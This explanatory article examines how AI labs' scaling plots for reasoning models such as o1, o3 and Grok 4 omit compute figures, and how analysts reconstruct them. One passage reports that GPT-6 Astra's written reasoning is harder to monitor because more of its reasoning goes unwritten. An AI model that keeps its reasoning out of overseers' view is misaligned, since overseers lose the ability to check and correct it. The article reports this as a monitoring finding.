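# Undisclosed compute in reasoning-model scaling plots, and attempts to reconstruct it from outside

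## What does a scaling plot for a reasoning model show?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A scaling plot for such a model shows test performance on the vertical axis and computation, or "compute", on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) set the pattern by introducing the o1 model with two charts that showed accuracy rising with compute but had no numbers on the compute axes. Other laboratories have since announced reasoning models with similar charts, and most have also not disclosed the size of their training runs. Outside analysts have tried to estimate the missing quantities from figures that became public.

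The vertical axis usually shows accuracy on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition with 15 problems that have numerical answers. Laboratories tend to report "pass@1", the share of problems a model gets right with a single attempt at each. Because a single attempt is a noisy measure, DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose papers supply many of the public figures in this field, samples 64 answers to each AIME problem and averages the results.

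The horizontal axis takes more explaining because developers use compute for a reasoning model in three places and measure it in at least two units.

### Where the compute goes

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage fluently but has had no particular practice at working through problems. It gets that practice in reinforcement learning (RL), where it attempts problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The compute used to answer each question after training is called test-time compute.

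DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clean public example of what the RL stage adds, because the company applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no other training in between. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step took 32 questions and generated 16 complete answers, called rollouts, to each. Simple rules scored every rollout on whether the final answer matched the known solution or the code passed its tests, and on whether the text followed the required format. For each rollout, the algorithm subtracted the average score of its group of 16 and divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then made answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If all 16 rollouts score the same, the result is zero and the scores have no effect on the model. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, and pass@1 on AIME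 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

RL compute therefore has two parts, generating the rollouts and updating the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common setup in which some chips only generate rollouts while the rest update the model.

A reasoning model also uses more compute per answer than its base model, because it starts with a chain of thought that may run to thousands of tokens. The research group Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with "extended thinking" on as with it off. In the same analysis, Epoch's central estimate was that the earlier, non-reasoning models would have needed about ten times more pretraining to match the new scores, although the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. The estimates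 for individual Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, and Epoch attributed roughly half of those models' gains to the training and half to the longer answers.

Training compute and test-time compute are also hard to separate on a chart. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during RL, so a plot of its accuracy against RL compute partly reflects the increase in test-time compute. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. After training ended, taking a majority vote over several answers raised the model's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%.

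### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilisation

The basic unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. Nobody counts these one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the rule of thumb that the field still uses. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. Training thus costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

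compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because its developers published both inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of them on each token, and the calculation counts only these active parameters. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Analysts would usually round this to 3e24, because they care mostly about orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

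The rule is an approximation that leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the rule with a fuller count for six models and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10, too small a difference to affect their analysis. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses the same factor of 6 and puts the omitted attention compute at about 2% of the pretraining total.

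Answering takes less compute per token than training because there is no backward pass. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, counts 2 FLOP per active parameter per token for answering and 6 for training, plus an attention term that grows with the length of the text. That term matters more for a long chain of thought than for a short reply. Ignoring it, a 10,000-token answer from a model of V3's size takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and V3's pretraining compute would be enough to generate more than four billion such answers. By the same arithmetic, an RL token takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it.

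Companies that disclose anything at all often disclose GPU-hours instead. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. It is a measure of time on hardware, and it converts easily into money; at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining cost $5.3 million and R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours of RL cost about $200,000. Converting it into FLOP is less easy, because no chip works at full speed all the time. The share of its peak arithmetic that a run actually uses is its utilisation:

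FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The two methods can be checked against each other for V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that each chip managed 385 trillion FLOP per second in training, a utilisation of 38.94%. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12% more than the 6-FLOP rule gives. Attention accounts for the excess. The 385 trillion figure includes only the half of the grid of token pairs that the model needs, while a second figure in the paper, 432 trillion (43.73%), includes the whole grid. Since the two halves are equal, the needed half accounts for 47 trillion, the difference between the figures. Subtracting that from 385 trillion lowers the total to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 2% of the rule's estimate.

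So the two routes agree very well when a company publishes everything. But a utilisation figure depends on what the engineers count, and a change in that moved it by almost five percentage points while the chips did the same work. Utilisation also varies a good deal between runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pretraining and 18% once the slow warm-up after restarts is included. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours of such a run, and assumed the 30 to 40% that Epoch AI treats as typical of large-scale training, could overstate the FLOP by a factor of two.

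Converting chip time to arithmetic is even less reliable for RL. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which is 100,000 GPU-hours divided by 2.664 million. This ratio of chip time equals the ratio of arithmetic only if the chips were equally busy in both stages. There is no strong reason to expect that, because generating rollouts is a different kind of work from updating a model, and the chips doing the updates may have to wait for rollouts.

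### How to read a logarithmic axis

Scaling plots put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal additions (1, 2, 3, 4), as on an ordinary axis. Each tenfold step is called a decade, or an order of magnitude. The runs being compared may differ in compute by factors of thousands, so on an ordinary axis all but the largest would be crowded together at the left edge.

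A straight rising line on a logarithmic compute axis therefore shows diminishing returns. Suppose that accuracy climbs by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, from 40% at 1 unit to 50% at 10 units, 60% at 100 and 70% at 1,000. Each gain takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before it, and the last ten points account for 900 of the 1,000 units. At that rate, a developer who starts from a run at R1-Zero's price of $200,000 would need a $2 million run to gain ten points and a $20 million run to gain ten more.

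Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares charts that have a logarithmic horizontal axis with the usual chart of Moore's law, which plots the number of transistors on a chip against the year. The Moore's law chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and looks steady. Putting the logarithm on the horizontal axis instead makes slowing growth look steady.

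As a formula the straight line is

R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C_ref)

where R is performance, C is compute, R₀ is the performance at some reference amount C_ref, and B is the slope. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a local approximation to a curve that eventually flattens, as any accuracy curve has to, since no model can score above 100%. Within the range of the data the straight line fitted very well in that study. Beyond it, predictions for mathematics held up to about twice the compute, while those for coding and planning were more erratic. Twice the compute is less than a third of one decade on the axis.

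### What the pretraining papers disclosed

Compute requirements rise steeply in pretraining as well as in RL. The rate is known for pretraining because the early papers on the subject published their numbers.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured loss, the error in predicting the next token, on a named collection of web text and plotted it against compute in petaflop/s-days. They defined this unit as 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which puts V3's pretraining at about 38,000 petaflop/s-days. They also published the fitted curve, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Readers can calculate from this that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

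Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. One set of experiments compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their fitted equation was

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, and the other terms are the penalties for having a limited amount of each. The equation is of practical use to a stranger. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens; put those in and the loss comes out at 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs roughly the same compute and comes out at 1.94. DeepMind built the smaller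 model, called it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

That result overturned part of the earlier work. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that, with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference to two features of the earlier experiments. The earlier team had used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for all its models, which made shorter runs look worse than they had to, and most of its models were very small.

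DeepMind said that it would not make Chinchilla publicly available, but it did publish model sizes, token counts, FLOP, losses and the fitted equation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the underlying dataset from what DeepMind had published and used it to re-examine the fit and its reported confidence intervals.

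## What did the laboratories publish, and what did they leave out?

OpenAI stopped publishing details such as training compute before it announced its first reasoning model. Its GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training compute. The report still included scaling plots, but they set GPT-4's training compute to 1 and showed the compute of smaller runs as fractions of it. Readers could see that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and how accurate the prediction was, but not how many FLOP any run had used.

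The charts for reasoning models have mostly given away less than that.

### The two o1 panels

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with two scatter plots of its pass@1 accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for training compute and one for test-time compute. The full caption is "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". Each panel spans about two orders of magnitude of compute, according to outside measurements.

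In the accompanying text, OpenAI wrote that o1 improves with "more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)", so the training panel presumably counts RL compute and leaves out pretraining. But the company did not say whether the dots are snapshots of one run or the end points of several runs of different lengths. A snapshot from the middle of a long run may score worse than a run planned to end there, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a problem of this kind in the early pretraining experiments. OpenAI also did not give the length of the answers at each dot, so the training panel may partly reflect longer answers, as R1-Zero's curve does.

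OpenAI also did not describe how it made the model think for more or less time in the test-time panel. Elsewhere in the post, it reported scores at the "maximal test-time compute setting" without defining that setting. The best clue to the scale came from Hunter Lightman, one of the o1 researchers, who described the model as thinking for a few minutes at a time in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

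The same post does contain test-time figures that a reader can count, though they are not on the chart. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME. It scored 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. Sixty-four attempts use about 64 times as much compute as one, and the vote raised accuracy by nine percentage points. In the chart's test-time panel, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% as compute increases about 100 times. The vote started from a higher score, where gains are harder to find, but the comparison suggests that the return on test-time compute depends on how the developer uses it.

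OpenAI also reported submission counts for a programming contest. It trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362. OpenAI's post doesn't give the amount of compute used for the extra training.

OpenAI did label the vertical axis, AIME accuracy, but even there its published results for GPT-4o, the older model it used for comparison, differ slightly. In the main text, GPT-4o solves 12% of the AIME problems on average. In the appendix, it solves 9.3% with one attempt and 13.4% with a vote over 64 attempts.

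Noam Brown, another of the researchers, told Sequoia Capital that before the release the team had wondered whether people would recognise the significance of the test-time result, which he called "kind of a subtle point". He said the team's intended message was less about the model it was releasing than about "where it's headed". The omissions matter because the charts were the main public evidence for that forecast.

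### A tenfold increase for o3

OpenAI published its next plot in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025), where it reported that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and inference-time reasoning and still saw clear gains. It did not name the starting point, which was presumably o1. It also said it was retracing the scaling path of its earlier GPT models, "this time in RL", which suggests that the training figure refers to RL compute.

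OpenAI showed the plot 18 minutes and 45 seconds into its o3 livestream announcement, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reproduces it. It shows AIME accuracy for successive versions of o1 and then o3, with the final o3 at ten times the training compute of o1. The first version of o1 on the plot has four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 and scores around 25%. According to Epoch, the presenters said nothing about the plot beyond what was on the screen.

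Epoch did not date the video, and OpenAI presented o3 twice, as a preview in December 2024 and at its release in April 2025. The video is almost certainly from the April stream, because the tenfold increase on the chart matches the claim in that day's post, which includes a replay. According to *Announcement* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the stream began at 17:00 UTC on 16 April. The chart seems to have attracted little notice at the time. *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors* (Buntz, 2025) covered the event the same day and quoted several presenters on tools, coding and benchmark scores, but did not mention the chart.

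The label on the horizontal axis leaves unclear whether it shows RL compute or total training compute. Epoch AI makes a good argument that it shows RL compute. A model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute would probably be hopeless at AIME, but the chart shows a score of about 25% at that point. A total-compute axis would also imply that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 on top of badly unfinished pretraining. Epoch adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures training compute for reasoning models.

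If the whole chart covers four orders of magnitude of compute and o3 accounts for the last, the versions of o1 cover three. The September 2024 training panel covered about two. OpenAI did not say how the two charts are related, so an outsider cannot tell whether they plot the same training run.

OpenAI also changed more than compute between o1 and o3. It trained o3 through RL to use tools, such as a Python interpreter and web search, and to decide when to use them. It did not disclose whether the two models share a base model. Some of the improvement between the last o1 dot and the last o3 dot may therefore come from changes other than compute.

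For test-time compute, OpenAI switched to measuring cost. The April post has charts of performance against cost on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comparing o3 with o1 and o4-mini with o3-mini. OpenAI wrote that o3 does better than o1 at equal cost and latency, and better still if allowed to think longer. The extra order of magnitude in "inference-time reasoning" therefore seems to describe the most reasoning o3 can use, since its ordinary answers need not cost more than o1's. Cost is a more practical axis than compute without numbers, but it combines the number of tokens with the cost of each one, so a model that is cheaper per token moves to the left even if its chains of thought are just as long.

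The launch produced some measures of effort in units other than FLOP. Buntz reported that o3 averaged 37 command-line interactions for each software bug it repaired in one benchmark, and quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on a task that had taken 600 consecutive tool calls. Converting either count into FLOP requires the number of tokens between calls.

### Grok 4 and the meaning of "ten times"

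xAI made the boldest claim about the scale of RL when it launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. *Grok 4* (2025) reports that the company used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 AI chips, to run RL "at pretraining scale". It also reports that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times more compute-efficient, and that the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

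xAI gave more figures than OpenAI had, but none of them establishes the size of the run. Calculating GPU-hours also requires knowing how long the run lasted and how much of the cluster it used. One week on all 200,000 chips would be 33.6 million GPU-hours, compared with 2.664 million for all of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. "Pretraining scale" describes the run only relative to pretraining compute, which xAI did not publish in the announcement.

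The phrase "had been used previously" does not specify by whom, and accounts of the comparison differ. At the launch event, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba credited the cluster with allowing ten times more RL compute than any rival model, according to Buntz (2025) in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*. A week later, Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information that Grok 4 used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, applied the order of magnitude to the previous version's training as a whole.

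A bar chart at the Grok 4 launch showed the model's pretraining compute as level with Grok 3's, and its RL compute as about equal to its pretraining compute. If pretraining took 100 units for each model, and Grok 4's RL also took 100 units, ten times Grok 3's, then Grok 3 used 110 units in total and Grok 4 used 200. The tenfold increase in RL compute would then be only a 1.8-fold increase in total training compute.

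Musk went further and told the audience that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, because xAI had raised training by an order of magnitude at each step. Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), an automatic transcript of the event, records a colleague then reminding the audience that "there are two types of training compute". The step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 was in pretraining and the step to Grok 4 was in RL. On the figures above, Grok 2 would have taken about 11 units, which makes Grok 4's total about 18 times larger. Musk got 100 by multiplying a tenfold rise in pretraining compute by a tenfold rise in RL compute.

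xAI also did not specify whether its order-of-magnitude increase in compute includes the sixfold efficiency gain. Companies sometimes report "effective" compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. If xAI's figure includes the gain, the chips did only about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as before. If it does not, the run used about 60 times as much effective compute as the earlier one.

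The post's chart, "Performance over training", has the same problem. xAI labelled the horizontal axis only "Compute". The vertical axis shows pass@1 accuracy on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by subject experts. By then, AIME scores had little room to rise, since o3 with access to Python had scored 98.4% on the 2025 papers.

Parts of the xAI chart are labeled "No tool", "With tool" and "TTC", which presumably stands for test-time compute. According to Metacast's transcript, the presenters said that accuracy without tools rose from single digits to about 25%, and that a single copy of the model with tools reached about 40%. Grok 4 Heavy, in which several copies work on a question in parallel and compare results, exceeded 50%. Musk said Heavy used roughly an order of magnitude more test-time compute.

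That last figure is useful because it shows a gain of about ten points for roughly ten times the compute, but it fits badly on a chart of performance over training. A developer trains a model once but uses test-time compute on every question, so the two need separate axes, which OpenAI gave them in 2024. Tools complicate the comparison further, because xAI trained Grok 4 to use them but not Grok 3. xAI also expanded its training problems from mainly mathematics and code to many other fields, and described the collection as "massive" without saying how many problems it contained.

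### Tokens, minutes and levels of effort

Anthropic and Google disclosed more about test-time compute. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it plotted AIME accuracy against the number of thinking tokens. Google's report on the Gemini 2.5 models, published later that year, plotted accuracy against the "thinking budget", a limit on those tokens. An outsider can compare such a curve with another model's, or try to reproduce it. To convert the tokens into FLOP, they would also need the number of active parameters, and the charts don't show how much RL went into training the model.

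Launches in 2026 have added other measures, such as time per task. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but the body of the post gives no compute figure for any of them. It reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

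Customers care how many minutes a task takes, but that time is a poor guide to compute. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price. Switching this mode on could halve the minutes per task while the model writes the same tokens.

Token counts may also be getting less informative. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and said one reason is that Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, token counts capture less of the difference between models. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reported a higher score with "substantially fewer output tokens" but did not give the counts in the main text.

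Each headline score for Astra is also the best at any effort level, so different rows of the results may come from different points on its test-time curve. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, introduced on 9 June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), has five such levels, from low to max. Named levels are even less informative than an unnumbered logarithmic axis, because the names don't indicate whether "max" uses twice the compute of "low" or a hundred times as much. *Behold Mythos!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes the five levels and lists the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable*, describes the model as able to work "for days at a time".

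### The omissions side by side

| Announcement | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Span | Ratio stated | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Loss | Training compute, with GPT-4 set to 1 | More than four decades | Every run as a fraction of GPT-4 | FLOP, model size, training data |
| OpenAI, o1 training panel, 2024 | AIME, pass@1 | Train-time compute, log scale, no numbers | About two decades | None | Unit, run size, base model, tokens per answer, number of runs |
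| OpenAI, o1 test-time panel, 2024 | AIME, pass@1 | Test-time compute, log scale, no numbers | About two decades | None | Unit, tokens per answer, method of varying thinking time |
| o3 launch video, 2025, as shown by Epoch AI | AIME accuracy | Training compute, probably RL only | Four decades | o3 at 10 times o1 | Run size, base models, tokens per answer, number of runs |
| OpenAI, o3 post, 2025 | AIME and GPQA accuracy | Cost | Several settings per model | "An additional order of magnitude" in training and in inference | Tokens per answer, run size, base models |
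| xAI, Grok 4 chart, 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, pass@1 | "Compute" | Not given | "Over an order of magnitude"; sixfold efficiency | Unit, baseline, run length, tokens per answer, number of runs |
| Grok 4 launch slide, 2025 | Training compute | One bar per model | Not applicable | RL about equal to pretraining | FLOP or GPU-hours for either part |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 score | Minutes per task, given in the text | Roughly 40 to 75 minutes | 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol | Tokens per task, RL and pretraining compute |

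DeepSeek's equivalent chart for R1-Zero has training steps on its horizontal axis, which are not a unit of compute either. But DeepSeek published the model size and rollout counts, so a reader who knows the average rollout length can calculate the compute.

OpenAI could have made its training charts almost as useful as fully labelled ones by publishing the FLOP figure for any one dot. On a logarithmic axis with a known spacing, that figure is enough to calculate all the others. Without it, an outsider knows only the ratios between the dots' compute values.

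## What can be read from a compute axis without numbers?

Ratios survive the loss of the numbers because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Suppose that a developer plots accuracy against FLOP and then redraws the chart in petaflop/s-days. Every compute figure shrinks by a factor of 8.64 × 10¹⁹, so every dot moves left by the same distance, just under 20 decades, and the gaps between the dots stay as they were. For any change of unit that multiplies the figures by k,

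log(k × C) = log k + log C

and log k is the same for every dot. The straight-line formula R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C_ref) can absorb the change in R₀ and keep its slope B, the gain in accuracy per decade. On an ordinary axis the same change of unit would alter the slope.

Readers lose little when the numbers are removed from a compute axis, provided they can still tell how wide a decade is. If they can't, a 33-point rise across a panel could mean 33 points per decade (if the panel covers one decade) or about 8 (if it covers four). Tick marks usually show the width. On a logarithmic axis with ticks at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the gap from 1 to 2 takes up 30% of the decade and the gap from 9 to 10 less than 5%. This bunching repeats once per decade, with or without labels.

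A compute axis without numbers doesn't show absolute compute. A chart spanning four orders of magnitude looks the same whether the runs went from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP or from 10²² to 10²⁶. From a chart of GPQA scores with a labelled axis, Epoch AI could report that most models with less than 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute did little better than chance, and that accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute after that. OpenAI's training charts allow a similar measurement of the gain per tenfold increase, but not of the compute at which gains begin.

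Whether a curve shifts or steepens also matters for judging progress. As Ord pointed out in the Forethought essay on these charts, a shift to the left means that the same performance takes less compute by a constant factor. A steeper curve is a bigger achievement because the saving grows as performance rises. The essay's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. It halves the exponent in the compute needed for searching, which doubles the slope on a chart of this kind.

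### The slopes on the o1 and o3 charts

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured OpenAI's charts this way in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and found that both o1 panels cover almost exactly two orders of magnitude of compute. His later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a version of the figure in which OpenAI included relative numbers on the compute axes. These numbers confirm the range but don't give the compute in FLOP.

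| Chart | Accuracy on AIME | Decades | Points per decade | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% at that slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, training compute | 33% to 66% | 2 | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
| o1, test-time compute | 20% to 80% | 2 | 30 | 100 times |
| o1 and o3, training compute | 26% to 88% | 4 | 15.5 | 7,400 times |

The accuracies and decades are Ord's readings, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Ord rounds the training slope to half the test-time slope, which gives a factor of 10,000 instead of 4,300 or 7,400. That is fair as an order of magnitude, but the slope affects an exponent, so a small error in it can produce a large error in the result. Ord's argument that RL scales poorly depends on this gap between the slopes.

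The gap between training and test-time compute remains after allowing for where OpenAI's panels fall on an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. On a standard S-curve (the logistic), each decade of compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. Going from 33% to 66% takes the odds from about 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of four over two decades, so the odds double with each decade of training compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes them from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16 over two decades, so they quadruple with each decade of test-time compute. The o3 chart gives a factor of 2.1 per decade.

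The straight line on the o3 chart cannot continue for long, because at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would reach 100% with about six times o3's compute. Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, an automatic transcript of the o3 launch, records a joke that extending the line would put o4 at 110%.

The o3 chart is also weaker confirmation of the o1 slope than it looks. Only the last of its four decades of compute is certainly new. The other three belong to o1, and some of their points may come from the same training that produced the September 2024 panel.

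Ord also checks this against a different chart. If a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth about a threefold increase in test-time compute, then o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, should match o1's accuracy with about a third of the test-time compute. Ord measured a horizontal gap of about that size between the o1 and o3 curves. He treats the axis as a token count, but the comparison charts in OpenAI's launch post use cost, which a lower price per token would reduce even without more RL.

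Readers cannot identify the mechanism from the slopes either. The Forethought essay compares o1's test-time panel with results from brute force, where researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Those curves also looked fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but he based this mainly on how long o1 had taken to develop, because the chart offered little evidence.

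### RL compute or total compute?

Epoch AI argues that the o3 chart shows RL compute because, at the chart's left-hand end, a version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scores about 25% on AIME. Rough numbers strengthen the argument. Ord estimates that pretraining for models of this generation took about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the axis included pretraining, that version of o1 would have used about 10²¹ FLOP, which is within the range Hoffmann and colleagues used for their small experimental models. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would score close to zero, and Epoch notes that even frontier models struggled with the competition until late 2024. A smaller, more efficient model might do better than a barely trained large one, but 25% would still be remarkable.

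The spacing of the dots also suggests that the axis does not show total training compute. On a log axis, adding the same amount of pretraining compute to every dot would squeeze the dots together. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Those two models would be less than 0.04 decades apart, and all the earlier versions of o1 would fall in a still narrower strip to the left. Dots that share a base model can span four decades of total compute only if the RL for the last dot, o3, used at least about 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining. Ord reports a widespread belief that it used much less than pretraining.

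Epoch also wrote that the presenters clarified nothing aloud, but the Coconote transcript suggests that they clarified a little. A presenter said that OpenAI had used "more than 10 times the training compute" of o1 to produce o3, and that performance on tests like AIME kept rising as the company scaled up "compute on the x-axis". The conversation then turned straight to RL scaling and the gains from more RL compute. Nobody explicitly said that the axis showed RL compute, but it would be odd if it showed anything else.

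OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reprints the o1 figure with a caption that attributes the improvement to "additional RL training".

### What the charts leave open

It is unclear whether the dots are checkpoints (snapshots saved during one run) or the results of separate runs. OpenAI's alternative text for the o1 figure describes accuracy "during training", which sounds like checkpoints. Ord reads the o3 chart as o1's training progress followed by o3's, while Epoch refers to "versions" of o1. The difference matters for the slope. If the dots are checkpoints, and early ones scored worse than short runs planned to stop at the same amount of compute, the line would be too steep, and the true return on a larger run would be less than 16 points per tenfold increase in compute.

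Answer length along the training axis could matter more if it grew during RL, as R1-Zero's did. The test-time panel rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, answers that grew to 3.5 times their original length would account for half of the training panel's 33-point rise. If the o3 dots used the full extra order of magnitude in reasoning that OpenAI reported, that extra reasoning would be worth more than the whole gain the chart shows for a tenfold increase in training compute.

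Longer answers also increase the compute used in each training step, which has the opposite effect on the slope. In the comments on a forum copy of Ord's essay *How well does RL scale?*, Ord and a commenter estimated the size of this effect. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute would be half its slope against steps. That is about the size of the gap between the two o1 panels, though Ord was unsure of the calculation, which rests on a couple of large assumptions.

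Training compute is much easier to examine when researchers publish their set-ups. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tracks how the number of reasoning tokens changes during RL and uses that trend to compare training methods. Its 36-billion-parameter model was trained on competitive programming with 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems per step and a maximum context of 90,000 tokens, so each step generated at most about 46 million tokens. OpenAI's charts give neither the number of rollouts nor a limit on their length.

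If o1 and o3 had different base models, the line between them would also reflect that change, not just the added RL. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* says OpenAI made o1 by running RL on GPT-4o. OpenAI's competitive programming paper describes o3 as the result of further RL training, which suggests continuity, but does not name its base. If a better base added five points on AIME, it would account for about a third of the gain that the chart seems to show for a tenfold increase in RL compute.

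OpenAI has given somewhat inconsistent accounts of what else changed. At the o3 launch, a presenter said the company had not trained its earlier reasoning models to use tools. Two months before, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* had described o1 as trained to use external tools, especially for writing and running code. There was also more than one version of o3, and the chart does not identify which one it shows. The paper reports one set of programming results from an early checkpoint and another from a later version with more recent training data. The presenters said that the released model was less "benchmark optimized" than the version that produced the December 2024 scores.

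OpenAI also did not explain how it chose the dots or why it chose AIME. Ord knew of no OpenAI RL training curve for any other benchmark, and the slope could be quite different on another benchmark. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1,673 (the 89th percentile) and the early o3 checkpoint had 2,724 (the 99.8th). That gain of 1,051 rating points can't be converted directly into points on AIME, but few people would call it disappointing for roughly ten times the RL compute.

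The end points of the o1 panels are also puzzling. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME at the maximal test-time setting, but the training panel ends at about 66% and the test-time panel at about 80%. The 66% may reflect a shorter thinking time. If the last model in the training panel is the one in the test-time panel, 66% corresponds to about a third of the most test-time compute shown in the test-time panel. The 80% is harder to explain, because a "maximal" setting should score at least as high as any point in the panel. OpenAI may have used different AIME exams or a different version of o1 for the chart, or the difference may be noise.

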